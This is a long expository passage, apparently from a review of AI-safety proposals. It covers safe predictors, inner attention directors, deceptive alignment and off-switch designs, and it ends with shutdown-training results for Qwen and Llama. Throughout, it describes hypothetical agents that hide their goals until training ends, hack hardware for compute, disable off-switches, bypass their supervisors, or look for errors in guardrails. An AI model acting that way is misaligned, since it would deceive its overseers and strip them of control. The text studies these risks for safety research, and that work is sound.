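For anticipated effects, one suggestion is to divide the training error into two parts:

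J = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here *D* is the data, *Q_past* contains the beliefs that explain the data, and *Q_future* contains predictions of what will happen, including the effects of releasing a forecast. "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means treating the beliefs as fixed numbers while reducing the second error. Predictions about the future then have to fit the explanations, which can't change to make the future easier to predict. The authors haven't yet worked out whether this satisfies their formal condition, consequence-invariance.

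That condition is a kind of symmetry. For example, a marker might move one step left or right along a line each turn, in a direction that published forecasts can influence. If nothing in the past distinguishes left from right, swapping them throughout a question should swap the answers. A predictor that satisfies this can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because the same rule would also have to steer it to −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. A partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require only that training treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. The condition gives less protection where the world has few such symmetries. For example, it is hard to say what the mirror image of "the company buys more processors" would be.

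Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio illustrates why he thinks this is unlikely with the game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player has to make about 100 moves, random play has a 10^−200 chance of winning. A predictor that took power by misleading people would also need many coordinated errors. "Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor" turns this into a bound:

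P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Among predictors with the same training error, some share may be dangerous. *R* is the largest that share can be at any level of error, before training favours some predictors over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply it. If, for illustration, *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. On this view both quantities are small, but *C* could be large if training favoured an inner agent for some other reason, perhaps because an agent is a simple way to predict well.

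Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment, because even a predictor with no stake in the outcome has to deal with the bank. Bengio and colleagues would have it answer questions such as "If we publish 10%, how likely is the bank to fail?" A forecast *q* is consistent if

q = Q(failure | we publish q),

where *Q* is the predictor's answer. Both 10% and 99% pass this test. Separate code would choose between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that does less harm. This takes the choice out of the predictor, but someone still has to decide which future the system should help bring about.

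Users could also ask what would happen if someone deleted the answer unread, as with a counterfactual oracle. But suppose the predictor is certain that people will read it. The assumption *X* then has a probability of zero, and the usual formula

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

gives 0/0, so any answer is as good as another. Armstrong and O'Rorke's random device avoids this problem by giving deletion a real chance of happening.

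### Turning the predictor into an agent

Even a perfectly safe predictor could become the main component of an agent. A short program could prompt it to predict what a skilled agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the predicted action, add the result to the next prompt and repeat. The program would contain the goal, and the predictor would supply the knowledge and planning ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that users might do this, perhaps without intending to.

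When someone raised this at his talk, Bengio replied that such agency would be under human control, since people who don't want it can avoid asking what an agent would do. Those who do ask will face instrumental goals again. This control is an advantage over having an agent that nobody knew was there, but it depends on people deciding not to build one. Gwern's economic argument suggests that many companies will build one.

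Bengio's answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], with and without the proposed output. If an output would raise the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block it.

An agent might search for cases that the guardrail gets wrong, so the 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Bengio and colleagues' safety bound covers harm caused by the predictor's misalignment, but doesn't guarantee the safety of agents that people build with the predictor. Someone who controlled the whole system could also remove the guardrail. The 2025 proposal calls for legislation and international treaties as well as technical safeguards.

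## The view that an inner agent would not look beyond its own computation

Bengio and colleagues want a predictor with no goals at all. Cohen and Hutter are willing to suppose that a predictor contains a goal-directed chooser of thoughts. They argue that it would still be safe, because it would never come to believe that its choices affect anything outside the computation. (Cohen is also a co-author of both Scientist AI proposals.)

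Their paper is about imitation learners, which are predictors trained to guess what a person would do next. A language model trained only to predict human writing is one example.

### The Attention Director Argument

Cohen and Hutter trace the argument they attack to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and call it the Attention Director Argument. Their version has five steps:

1. A system that learns to imitate people is predicting what they would do.
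2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and then put all available resources into the goal.
5. The attention director will recognise this and do it.

They don't dispute the first three steps. They object to the word "most" in step 4, because the claim is more plausible for long-term goals than for making a prediction, which is finished almost immediately. In the shutdown example, the agent with the shorter horizon left the switch alone. Most of their case is against step 5.

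The five steps go further than Yudkowsky's text. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues for something like steps 2 and 3, but doesn't state that the chooser would do best to control humanity, which comes from the general argument about instrumental goals. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they rewrote all the arguments they discuss, and that some of the originals had gaps to fill. Their rebuttal is about whether an oracle's goals would make it dangerous, so someone could accept all of it and still agree with Yudkowsky that an oracle needs goals.

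### Two models of the same choices

Cohen and Hutter describe two sets of beliefs that the attention director could have about the results of its choices.

In Model N, the inner agent's choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. If it directs attention to the word "charge", some numbers change, the network gives a probability for "size", and nothing after that matters. In Model M, the same choices are also events in a computer on Earth and could affect things outside it. For example, a burst of heavy calculation might draw enough power to trip a circuit breaker.

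Both models contain a lot of information about Earth, because the director has to help predict the people who live there. They differ only in whether the director's choices can change Earth. In Model N, information comes in from Earth, but the director's choices have no effect there.

The two models fit the director's past experience equally well, because the only result it could observe from choosing a thought was a better or worse prediction. Model M needs an extra component to describe effects the director has never seen, so Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, favours Model N. A director that believes Model N doesn't think it can seize anything, so it has no reason to try.

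Scientist AI's weighting rule illustrates how this might work. If Model M takes 10 more bits to describe than Model N, Model N gets 1,024 times as much weight. Suppose, as with thoughts A and B, that the director has reached 90% accuracy and that any further action carries a penalty of 0.05. Under Model M, one available action would obtain another processor and raise the accuracy to 100%. Under Model N, the same action would have no effect. The expected gain is 0.10/1,025, or about 0.0001, much less than the penalty.

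If the director also cares about later predictions, the action becomes worthwhile once the new processor would improve more than about 500 of them by the same amount, even though the director still thinks Model M is almost certainly false. With 30 extra bits instead of 10, the processor would have to improve more than 500 million predictions. The argument therefore works only if the horizon is short or the difference in complexity is very large. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate the difference, but they give a reason to expect a short horizon. Training keeps the director only because it helps with predictions, and modelling what happens after a prediction would be wasted effort.

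### Why knowing about Earth might not be enough

One objection is that a director with broad knowledge of Earth will know about the computer it runs on, which is part of Earth. Its general knowledge would then already include Model M, and leaving out the link would take extra work.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that choosing requires the director to consider actions it won't take. Suppose it is comparing thoughts A and B, and will choose A. A complete description of Earth includes a computer running A, but no computer running B. To work out how B would affect Earth, the director would have to find that computer in its model, replace A with B in the computer's memory, and calculate what follows. This surgery on the model, as Cohen and Hutter call it, is the extra component that makes Model M more complex.

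Their second reply is that a world-model used for making choices must have inputs and outputs, which the world itself doesn't have. The model takes in a possible action and returns what the agent would observe. The laws of physics inside the model don't determine where the action goes in, so something else has to specify where.

A worker in a railway signal box might have a complete plan of the line but have only ever seen the levers light a lamp on the desk when pulled in the right order. The worker could know everything about the railway and still treat the levers as a puzzle about the lamp, because the plan shows a signal box with levers but doesn't mark it as the worker's own.

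Most people would soon guess, though, and the argument seems weakest here. The predictor's training text describes many computers and may even include articles about this argument. To reach Model M, the director would only have to treat its own choices as happening in one of those computers. That could take very few extra bits, because the concepts needed for this change are already there.

Cohen and Hutter would probably answer that training will favour this step only if it improves predictions. They point out that planning programs work well without identifying themselves with any part of the world. Such a program only needs to predict what its available actions will do. This is a good reason to think the director doesn't need Model M, but a weaker reason to think the director would never arrive at it.

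### The first side channel

The director would have evidence for Model M if it saw even one of its choices affect the outside world. Cohen and Hutter think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, because engineers work hard to make computers follow their programs and do nothing else. Until it happens, a director that believes Model N has no reason to look for side channels.

Hardware errors occur, and a long training run involves an enormous number of calculations. But the director wouldn't learn much from one strange event. It would have to observe the effect before the computation ended and connect it to a particular choice. If a Rowhammer-style error flipped a bit in the same machine, the director might only conclude that its computation had some odd rules, which would fit a slightly amended Model N.

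A much bigger limitation is that many AI systems are meant to affect the world while they run. A program that operates a computer through its screen clicks a button and receives a new page as input. Model N can't explain that input if it covers only the network's own calculations. The argument about the attention director therefore fits a purely predictive base model much better than a finished product.

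Cohen and Hutter consider the risk of extinction from imitation learners small, and far smaller than the risk from agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without placing the same burdens on imitation learners.

### Publication and replies

Cohen and Hutter published the paper in *AI Magazine* in late 2025, more than a year after a preprint appeared. It rebuts six arguments, starting with the Attention Director Argument. According to the preprint, none of the six had been peer reviewed.

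When Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, the critical replies were about its opening argument, not about Models N and M. According to that argument, a system that took total control over humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, because no human has ever gained such control and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction.

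Matthew Barnett agreed with the paper's conclusion but found this argument weak. He said that nobody has ever had the ability to take over the world, so we have no data on what people would do with it. He thinks imitation learners are probably safe because they won't become that powerful, but he doesn't consider this a sound basis for long-run safety. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want mass death, and that a system imitating them could be very dangerous. Grilo answered that such people are unlikely to train the most powerful models, since Google's Gemini had cost $630 million.

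Barnett and Miller raised a separate problem. Even if an attention director had no interest in the outside world, the predictor could still act like a dangerous person if someone turned it into an agent.

### Byrnes's sealed bunker

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes makes a distinction much like the one between Models N and M. Each step of a program has consequences inside the program, which would be the same if the program ran encrypted in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Each step also has consequences that pass through the outside world, such as warming the room. Byrnes calls a program's processing "within-universe" if no step is more or less likely because of its expected outside consequences. Otherwise he calls it "4th-wall-breaking", after the imaginary wall between actors and their audience.

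A real robot breaks the fourth wall when it repeats a movement because it led to a reward, but a simulated robot that learns by the same method does not, since everything it affects is inside the program. A learner can also know about itself without breaking the fourth wall. Byrnes imagines a predictor that also has to guess its own internal activity from the previous moment. It might learn a lot about itself, but it could treat this as more data. It would break the fourth wall only if it changed its current activity to make the next guess easier.

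Byrnes expects good predictors to contain inner planners that search for a good way to make each guess. He thinks these planners are harmless as long as they stay "within-universe", meaning that they don't look beyond their own computation. If a planner used a slightly wrong test of what makes a good guess, it would guess badly on unfamiliar data until gradient descent corrected it.

Byrnes expected inner agents to stay within-universe because he thought gradient descent develops a behavior when doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves it further. Better planning of a guess meets this condition, but considering effects on the outside world does not, because in postdiction no outside effect can improve the guess. Byrnes called this a low-confidence hunch. He was much more confident that a system that really was within-universe wouldn't steal computing power or interfere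 with its off-switch.

### People who think they live in a simulation

Byrnes gives a counterexample to his own view. Some people think our world may be a computer simulation, and a few of them occasionally try to influence whoever is running it. If they are right about the simulation, they are looking beyond their own computation, even if their attempts fail. Human evolution did not select for influencing the operators of a simulation, but the behaviour appeared anyway as a by-product of our ability to model the world and act on it.

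This is also a problem for Cohen and Hutter. Someone who has never seen any sign of a world outside the simulation could explain their whole life without one. By Occam's razor they should ignore the more complicated model, yet some people act on it. The example doesn't show that this is common, and most people who have heard of the idea do nothing about it. But even one inner agent that acted on Model M at the wrong moment might cause trouble.

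Byrnes thinks it may be harder for a predictor than for a person to conceive of a world beyond its own computation. People already act on a world they only partly know, so it isn't much harder for them to suppose that it has another level. A predictor trained on fixed data has never acted on the outside world. One reader objected that a predictor of human text would have to model outside effects to predict articles about security flaws or AI safety. Byrnes replied that it could predict those articles and still treat the universe as something it was looking at from outside.

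His second worry is that the predictor might simulate one of these people. Suppose it models, step by step, someone who suspects that they are in a simulation and tries to break out through a flaw in the memory chips. Running the simulation might carry out the attack. Byrnes found this logic "pretty sound", but was mildly optimistic that a larger, well-designed machine would learn not to simulate hostile minds in such detail.

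In a related argument, Yudkowsky claimed in 2023 that if a predictor can simulate a person working out how to achieve something, the ability to work that out must exist somewhere inside the predictor. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs to be given a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do. If the predictor simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money from a bank account, the simulation produces a list of emails and payments in the computer's memory, without sending any email or spending any money.

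Making a plan would also carry it out only if the plan's actions consisted of writing particular values into that same memory. Cohen and Hutter say that nobody has shown why imitating people would require such a plan. The person trying to escape from the simulation would be making exactly this kind of plan, but such people are rare in human writing, and a rough guess at what they would type is probably good enough.

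### The case that the habit would generalize

The AI-safety researcher Lauro Langosco made the opposite argument in 2022. He assumes that engineers train a predictor on fixed data and never act on its guesses during training, and he grants that it therefore gets no direct reward for manipulating anyone. But he argues that a sufficiently general predictor will know that its predictions influence events once people start using them, and that it will be able to work out what would happen if it broke out of its computer.

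Knowing this doesn't logically require the predictor to do anything. Langosco expects trouble because of how the predictor became so general. Even before it can break out, it makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which computations to run first, and when to stop thinking and answer. Training has shaped all of these decisions to serve accurate prediction. Once the predictor can hack its hardware to get more computing power, the natural extension of this pattern is to use that ability for the same purpose.

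Langosco sees hacking the hardware as one more option for an attention director that already uses every option it has. Cohen and Hutter disagree because they think the director's model of its own choices doesn't extend beyond the computation, so hacking never becomes an option. Langosco thinks his conclusion should be the default assumption, but he isn't confident that the hacking will happen.

His argument depends on what the predictor learned in training. It may have learned to do whatever improves predictions, which would include hacking, or only to choose among particular computations in particular ways, which would not. Both would have produced the same behaviour in training, so we can't determine from the training score which one it learned.

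### Whether training would penalize early attempts

A critic of Langosco's post replied that gradient descent would remove such an agent before it became competent. If part of the network makes the current prediction worse to make later ones easier, it raises the current error, so gradient descent weakens that part. The later benefit doesn't offset this, because training doesn't account for how a prediction affects the world and, through it, the data.

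Langosco answered that a dangerous agent wouldn't make this mistake. While it was still unintelligent, it would only know how to predict well. Once it understood its situation, it would predict well on purpose until it could act, and by then it would be too late for training to correct it. It might also work out how to interfere on the first attempt, without practice.

The critic pointed out that many strange systems would pass the same test. A predictor could work perfectly in training and then crash, or show a picture of a paperclip, once people started using it. Langosco would need to explain why training should produce a hidden planner rather than one of these. An imperfect planner would also sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training.

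Suppose a planner normally gives the correct word a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69. When it wrongly concludes that training is over, it tries to influence its readers instead and gives the correct word a probability of only 0.1, for an error of 2.3. If it makes this mistake on 1% of the training examples, its average error rises by 0.016, so gradient descent will tend to weaken the habit. If it makes the mistake once in a million examples, the error rises by less than two millionths, which may be too little to matter, and if it never makes the mistake, the error does not rise.

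So the critic's argument depends on the planner being clumsy for a while, whereas Langosco's depends on it becoming careful before it tries anything. A clumsy period is more likely if the planner improves gradually. But a planner that had learned from human writing might already know a lot about deception and how AI training works by the time it first considered acting on its own.

Cohen and Hutter argue that even a planner that never made a mistake would gradually disappear. They are responding to deceptive alignment, an idea from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, in which an inner agent imitates people well during training to keep its weights from changing, then later pursues its own goal. They note that the paper claimed only that this could happen, and that its examples came from reinforcement learning.

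Some other part of the network would have to work out what a person would do, and the agent would only approve the answer every time. Constant approval requires no computation, so gradient descent would repurpose the agent's weights for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. If the agent and the imitator shared weights, the agent would still deteriorate, just as a network that recognises both pictures and music will lose its ability to recognise music if training continues only on pictures. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how engineers design the network.

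It also applies better to an agent that only waits than to an attention director. The director helps with every hard prediction, so training favors keeping its ability to plan. If it had a further goal, gradient descent might remove that goal, but only if the goal could be separated from the planning in the network.

### A goal that training finds because it is simple

Hubinger raised a different objection in the comments on Byrnes's post. Byrnes had argued that training doesn't reward a predictor for caring about the outside world. Hubinger replied that training might produce one that cares anyway, because it could be the simplest predictor that does well. He expects deception mainly for this reason, not because training selects for it directly.

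Byrnes found this plausible for a robot that runs a factory. The robot has to negotiate with suppliers, replace missing materials and repair itself, so it must be able to plan in the real world. The simplest design with that ability might pursue some trivial goal, such as making every pixel of its camera white. The robot would still do its job well, because otherwise people would replace it. But a predictor doesn't need to plan in the real world, so a system without that ability should be simpler and predict just as well.

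Byrnes then anticipated the reply that real-world planning might not be a separate part that training could leave out. A good predictor needs a model of the world and may need to search among possible strategies for making a guess, and combining the two could produce planning. Hubinger said this was basically his objection, and Byrnes tentatively disagreed with it.

Both sides argue from simplicity. Cohen and Hutter think that linking the director's choices to Earth would make the system more complicated. Hubinger thinks a system with a rich world-model and a general ability to search can already plan in the world, so confining the search to one computation might add complexity instead. Neither side has measured which is simpler in a trained network. The answer may also depend on the design, because a small router with a few fixed options is already confined, while a model that reasons in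 ordinary language uses the same words for its own thoughts as for the outside world.

An experiment could test which is right for a particular predictor. Engineers could make a certain pointless calculation switch on a second processor, and describe this in a text that the predictor reads. The predictor would never have seen it happen. A director with Model N would skip the calculation, because it would not connect the text with its own choices. If the director began running the calculation on hard questions, it would have made the link that Cohen and Hutter consider unlikely. If it didn't, the director of a more capable predictor still might.

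## The view that a model-building agent can be made to accept the off-switch

An agent that knows its choices affect the outside world may still leave its off-switch alone if its goals give it no reason to interfere. Some researchers expect capable agents to acquire this knowledge, so they try to design goals of this kind. Their designs suit an agent that engineers build deliberately, but they don't help with an inner agent that nobody knows about, because nobody chose its goal.

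### The off-switch game

Suppose an agent has planned an experiment but isn't sure that people would want it. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the experiment is worth +10 to them and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because it would pollute a river. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives such an agent three options. It can run the experiment without consulting the person in charge, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the agent off.

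Running the experiment immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the agent waits and the person judges correctly, she will allow a good experiment and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent therefore does better by 4 if it leaves the decision to her. In general, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where *U* is the value of the experiment to people and *π(U)* is the probability that the person allows an experiment of that value. If she never makes a mistake, Δ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the experiment might be good or bad. Her decision is useful for the same reason that a thought or an observation is, since it tells the agent something about which option is better.

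This works only if the agent wants what is good for people and treats her decision as evidence of what that is. If the agent thought she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and it would do better to go ahead.

The knowledge-seeking agents discussed earlier don't meet the first condition. An agent whose goal is to gain bits of information has no uncertainty about that goal, and a person's objection isn't evidence about how many bits it would gain. To use this design, engineers would have to give the agent the goal of helping people, with learning only as a means.

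### Mistaken people and confident agents

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *ε*, and the agent thinks the experiment is good with probability *p*, which is at least one half. Waiting is worth 10(*p* − *ε*) and going ahead is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so the advantage of waiting is 10(1 − *p* − *ε*).

| Agent's confidence that the experiment is good | Person is never wrong | Person is wrong 5% of the time | Person is wrong 20% of the time |
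|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

The agent should wait only when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. We sometimes want this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

Engineers could try to keep the agent less confident than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes the agent less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. An agent doing research has an enormous number of possible experiments, so the loss could be large. The game also assumes that asking takes no time or effort. An agent can't ask about each of the thousands of thoughts it might choose every second, so it could ask only about larger steps such as physical experiments.

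A model-building agent will tend to become more confident about what the people it serves want, because they are part of the world it studies. It may also have other ways to find this out. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time, and the agent could disable the switch, study records of what people have liked, and then decide with a 5% chance of error. This would be worth 5.5, compared with 5 for asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

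MIRI has a related objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI may be unsure of the colour, but it is certain about the paperclips. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues give a similar example of an agent whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

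If the agent's list of possible goals includes what people really want, and the agent learns well, it should usually be right by the time it is confident. The objection is strongest when the designers have left the right goal off the list. The agent could then become very confident in the wrong goal, which is when people would most need the switch.

### When the agent knows more than the person

A model-building agent will usually know things its supervisors don't, because its job is to find things out. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the agent and the person each have information the other lacks. It assumes that both want the same outcome and that the person is perfectly rational.

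In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has some code that works on only one version. Either is equally likely, and only the agent can tell which one it is. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
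| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, while running old code on the new system does little harm. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the agent always asks. If the user has version 1.0, the average value of saying yes is −1, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, the average is +2, so she says yes. Over the four equally likely cases, the average value of this policy is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent and the user do better if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. She answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the best they can do without talking to each other.

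So even an agent that shares a person's goal can have a reason to bypass her. Doing so benefits her on average, but Garber and colleagues point out that the score an agent maximises may leave out some of what people care about, and an agent that bypasses them to raise that score could be dangerous.

The obvious remedy is for the agent to say which code it has. The user would then allow only code that works, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can report everything it has observed, there is always a best policy in which it leaves the decision to the person. This is easy with two kinds of code, but much harder with years of observations and a network of billions of weights. (Methods for solving the ELK problem would help here.)

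Partial remedies can make things worse. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which allowing the agent one more message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking. In another variant, the agent always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, the best policy is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking and leave the other kind to her, because she can now judge it better. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice.

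They also prove that an agent that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask her. A model-building agent that became good enough at predicting people would come close to knowing that much. The design therefore seems to work best early on, while the agent still has a lot to learn from the people supervising it.

### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to make the agent not care whether people switch it off. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. Unlike an ordinary AI, an indifferent one would have no reason to take control of the detonator.

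Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this idea. The agent has a normal goal, *U_N*, and a goal of shutting down safely, *U_S*. It pursues the first unless someone presses a button, and then it pursues the second and receives a compensation

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a],

where *a* is what it did beforehand. The compensation makes being switched off worth exactly as much as the agent expected to gain if nobody pressed the button.

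In the earlier shutdown example, an agent that gained 1 bit a day and looked 30 days ahead could expect 8.6 bits if it complied and 28 if it disabled the switch. With full compensation, complying is worth 30 bits whether or not anyone uses the switch, so the agent won't give up anything to prevent a shutdown. Unlike the off-switch game, this method could be used with an agent that cares only about knowledge.

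However, Soares and colleagues found serious defects. The agent has no reason to make sure that people can also switch off the machines it builds. For example, an agent setting up an automated laboratory won't add an off-switch to it if doing so would delay the work enough to lose a tenth of a bit. If people then press the agent's own button and the laboratory keeps running, the agent will do badly on its shutdown goal, but the compensation will make up for that.

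The agent may also want to be switched off after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the amount the agent would get if nobody pressed the button is 10, and the compensation gives it 10 after tails too. If the agent couldn't reach the button, it might do something destructive after a disappointing result so that people would press it.

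Both problems arise because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. This also makes it a worse researcher. Suppose it can run either one 30-day experiment that yields 30 bits, all at the end, or a series of small experiments that yield 0.9 bits a day. Over 30 uninterrupted days the small experiments would yield only 27 bits, so the indifferent agent chooses the long one. But with a 10% risk of shutdown each morning, the agent has only a 4% chance of finishing it. On average, people would get 1.3 bits from the long experiment and 7.8 from the small ones.

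Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical button presses might stop the agent from building the arm. They were less hopeful about the laboratory problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. A safe shutdown is also hard to define. An agent controlling heavy machinery might endanger people nearby if it stopped at once, but dismantling everything safely might require it to keep running for days.

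### No preference between a long life and a short one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a newer proposal, which responds to a theorem of his own. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises the theorem in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. According to the theorem, under six assumptions about how an agent makes choices, an agent that prefers what will happen if the shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

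Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it stops. The agent in the shutdown example would prefer gaining 6 bits in six days to gaining 4 bits in six days, but it would have no preference between any six-day trajectory and any 30-day one. Disabling the switch would leave it with 2 fewer bits at every length, so it would have no reason to disable the switch.

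Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, a free biscuit with the coffee will probably make you choose the coffee. But if you can't choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician, a slightly higher salary for doctors probably won't decide it for you. An agent that was indifferent between a six-day trajectory and a 30-day one would choose the 30-day one if it offered slightly more.

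Engineers produce these preferences by running the agent through the same task many times and reducing its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. The reward might fall by 10% for each earlier run of that length. The agent then earns the most reward by varying the length at random and performing as well as it can at each length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents in small grid worlds.

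They score agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, so an agent that picks each of two lengths half the time scores 1 bit, while one that always picks the same length scores 0. Usefulness compares the agent's results with the best possible for the length it chose.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger networks and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The agents learned to be neutral and useful, and the larger networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also gave the language models a new kind of problem, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training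 lowered Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on at most 1% afterwards.

This is encouraging because the models carried the behaviour over to a situation they hadn't trained on. But a 30% chance of giving something up to influence shutdown is far too high for an agent that could do serious harm. Both models are also small, and *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes the results as early evidence.

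Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents perform worse. In his example, an agent plays a game with two coins that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, yet still gets a perfect usefulness score because the measure only compares games of the same length. Adding more coins to the longer game would make the loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who won't pay taxes because they would have more money whether or not they went to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

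A model-building agent that accepts the off-switch won't choose to keep running in order to learn more. But people could still leave it on, and while it was on it would try to learn as much as possible. Its unwillingness to keep itself running is the biggest drawback when its work depends on doing so, for example when it has to repair a power supply in the middle of a long experiment.

Thorstad thinks a simpler solution may be an agent that generally prefers to keep running but prefers to stop once people ask it to. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. But this solution requires training an agent to care reliably about people's requests, and many researchers who worry about shutdown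 doubt that engineers know how.

### Exploring with a mentor

An agent might also disable its off-switch because it hasn't tried that before. Even an agent with no desire to stay on could do this if it explores very thoroughly.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed earlier that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour can never stop taking risks. If each risk has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent of this kind that explores more when it expects to learn more, so even a sensible form of curiosity doesn't avoid the problem.

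More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become impossible. They assume that the agent never becomes sure of getting nearly the maximum reward forever, since it could then stop exploring. One such event is people switching the agent off, so eventually they will either do so or become unable to. The theorem puts no limit on how long this would take, and a real agent wouldn't explore so thoroughly.

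The proposed remedy is an agent that doesn't explore on its own. When it expects to learn something from exploring, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor, who could be a person, and watch what happens. It gives up the guarantee of approaching the best possible behaviour and aims only to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor never tampers with the off-switch, the agent won't tamper with it just to see what happens.

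The agent's knowledge then depends on what the mentor tries. In the earlier example of finding a point on a line to within 0.001, a learner that asked about the midpoint each time needed 10 examples. If the mentor chose examples at random, the agent would need on the order of 1,000. Learning a new concept could take even more, because the mentor might never think of the experiment that would reveal it.

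A mentor makes exploration safer but doesn't change the agent's goal. An agent that has watched people use off-switches, or read about them, can predict the effect of disabling its own without having tried it. If its goal gives it a reason to stay on, it may disable the switch as part of a plan. Engineers would therefore need to combine the mentor with one of the other designs.

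## Evidence on whether new concepts require an agent that acts

Designs for a safe off-switch matter most if a powerful world-model needs an agent. Bengio, Hubinger and their colleagues think it doesn't. If they are right, a network trained only to predict data should come to represent whatever produces the data and use that knowledge to answer new questions. Choosing its own data might help it learn faster, but shouldn't change what it can eventually learn.

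Byrnes expects such a network to do well with concepts that are easy to find in its training data, but to get stuck when it has to build a concept from others it hasn't learned yet. If he is right, using reinforcement to train how the network chooses its thoughts should make a visible difference. Cohen and Hutter's argument is compatible with either result because it assumes that the predictor contains an agent.

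An experiment can let a learner control what it observes, what it thinks about, or both. Most available studies don't compare learners with and without this control, so they provide only indirect evidence.

### A board that nobody described

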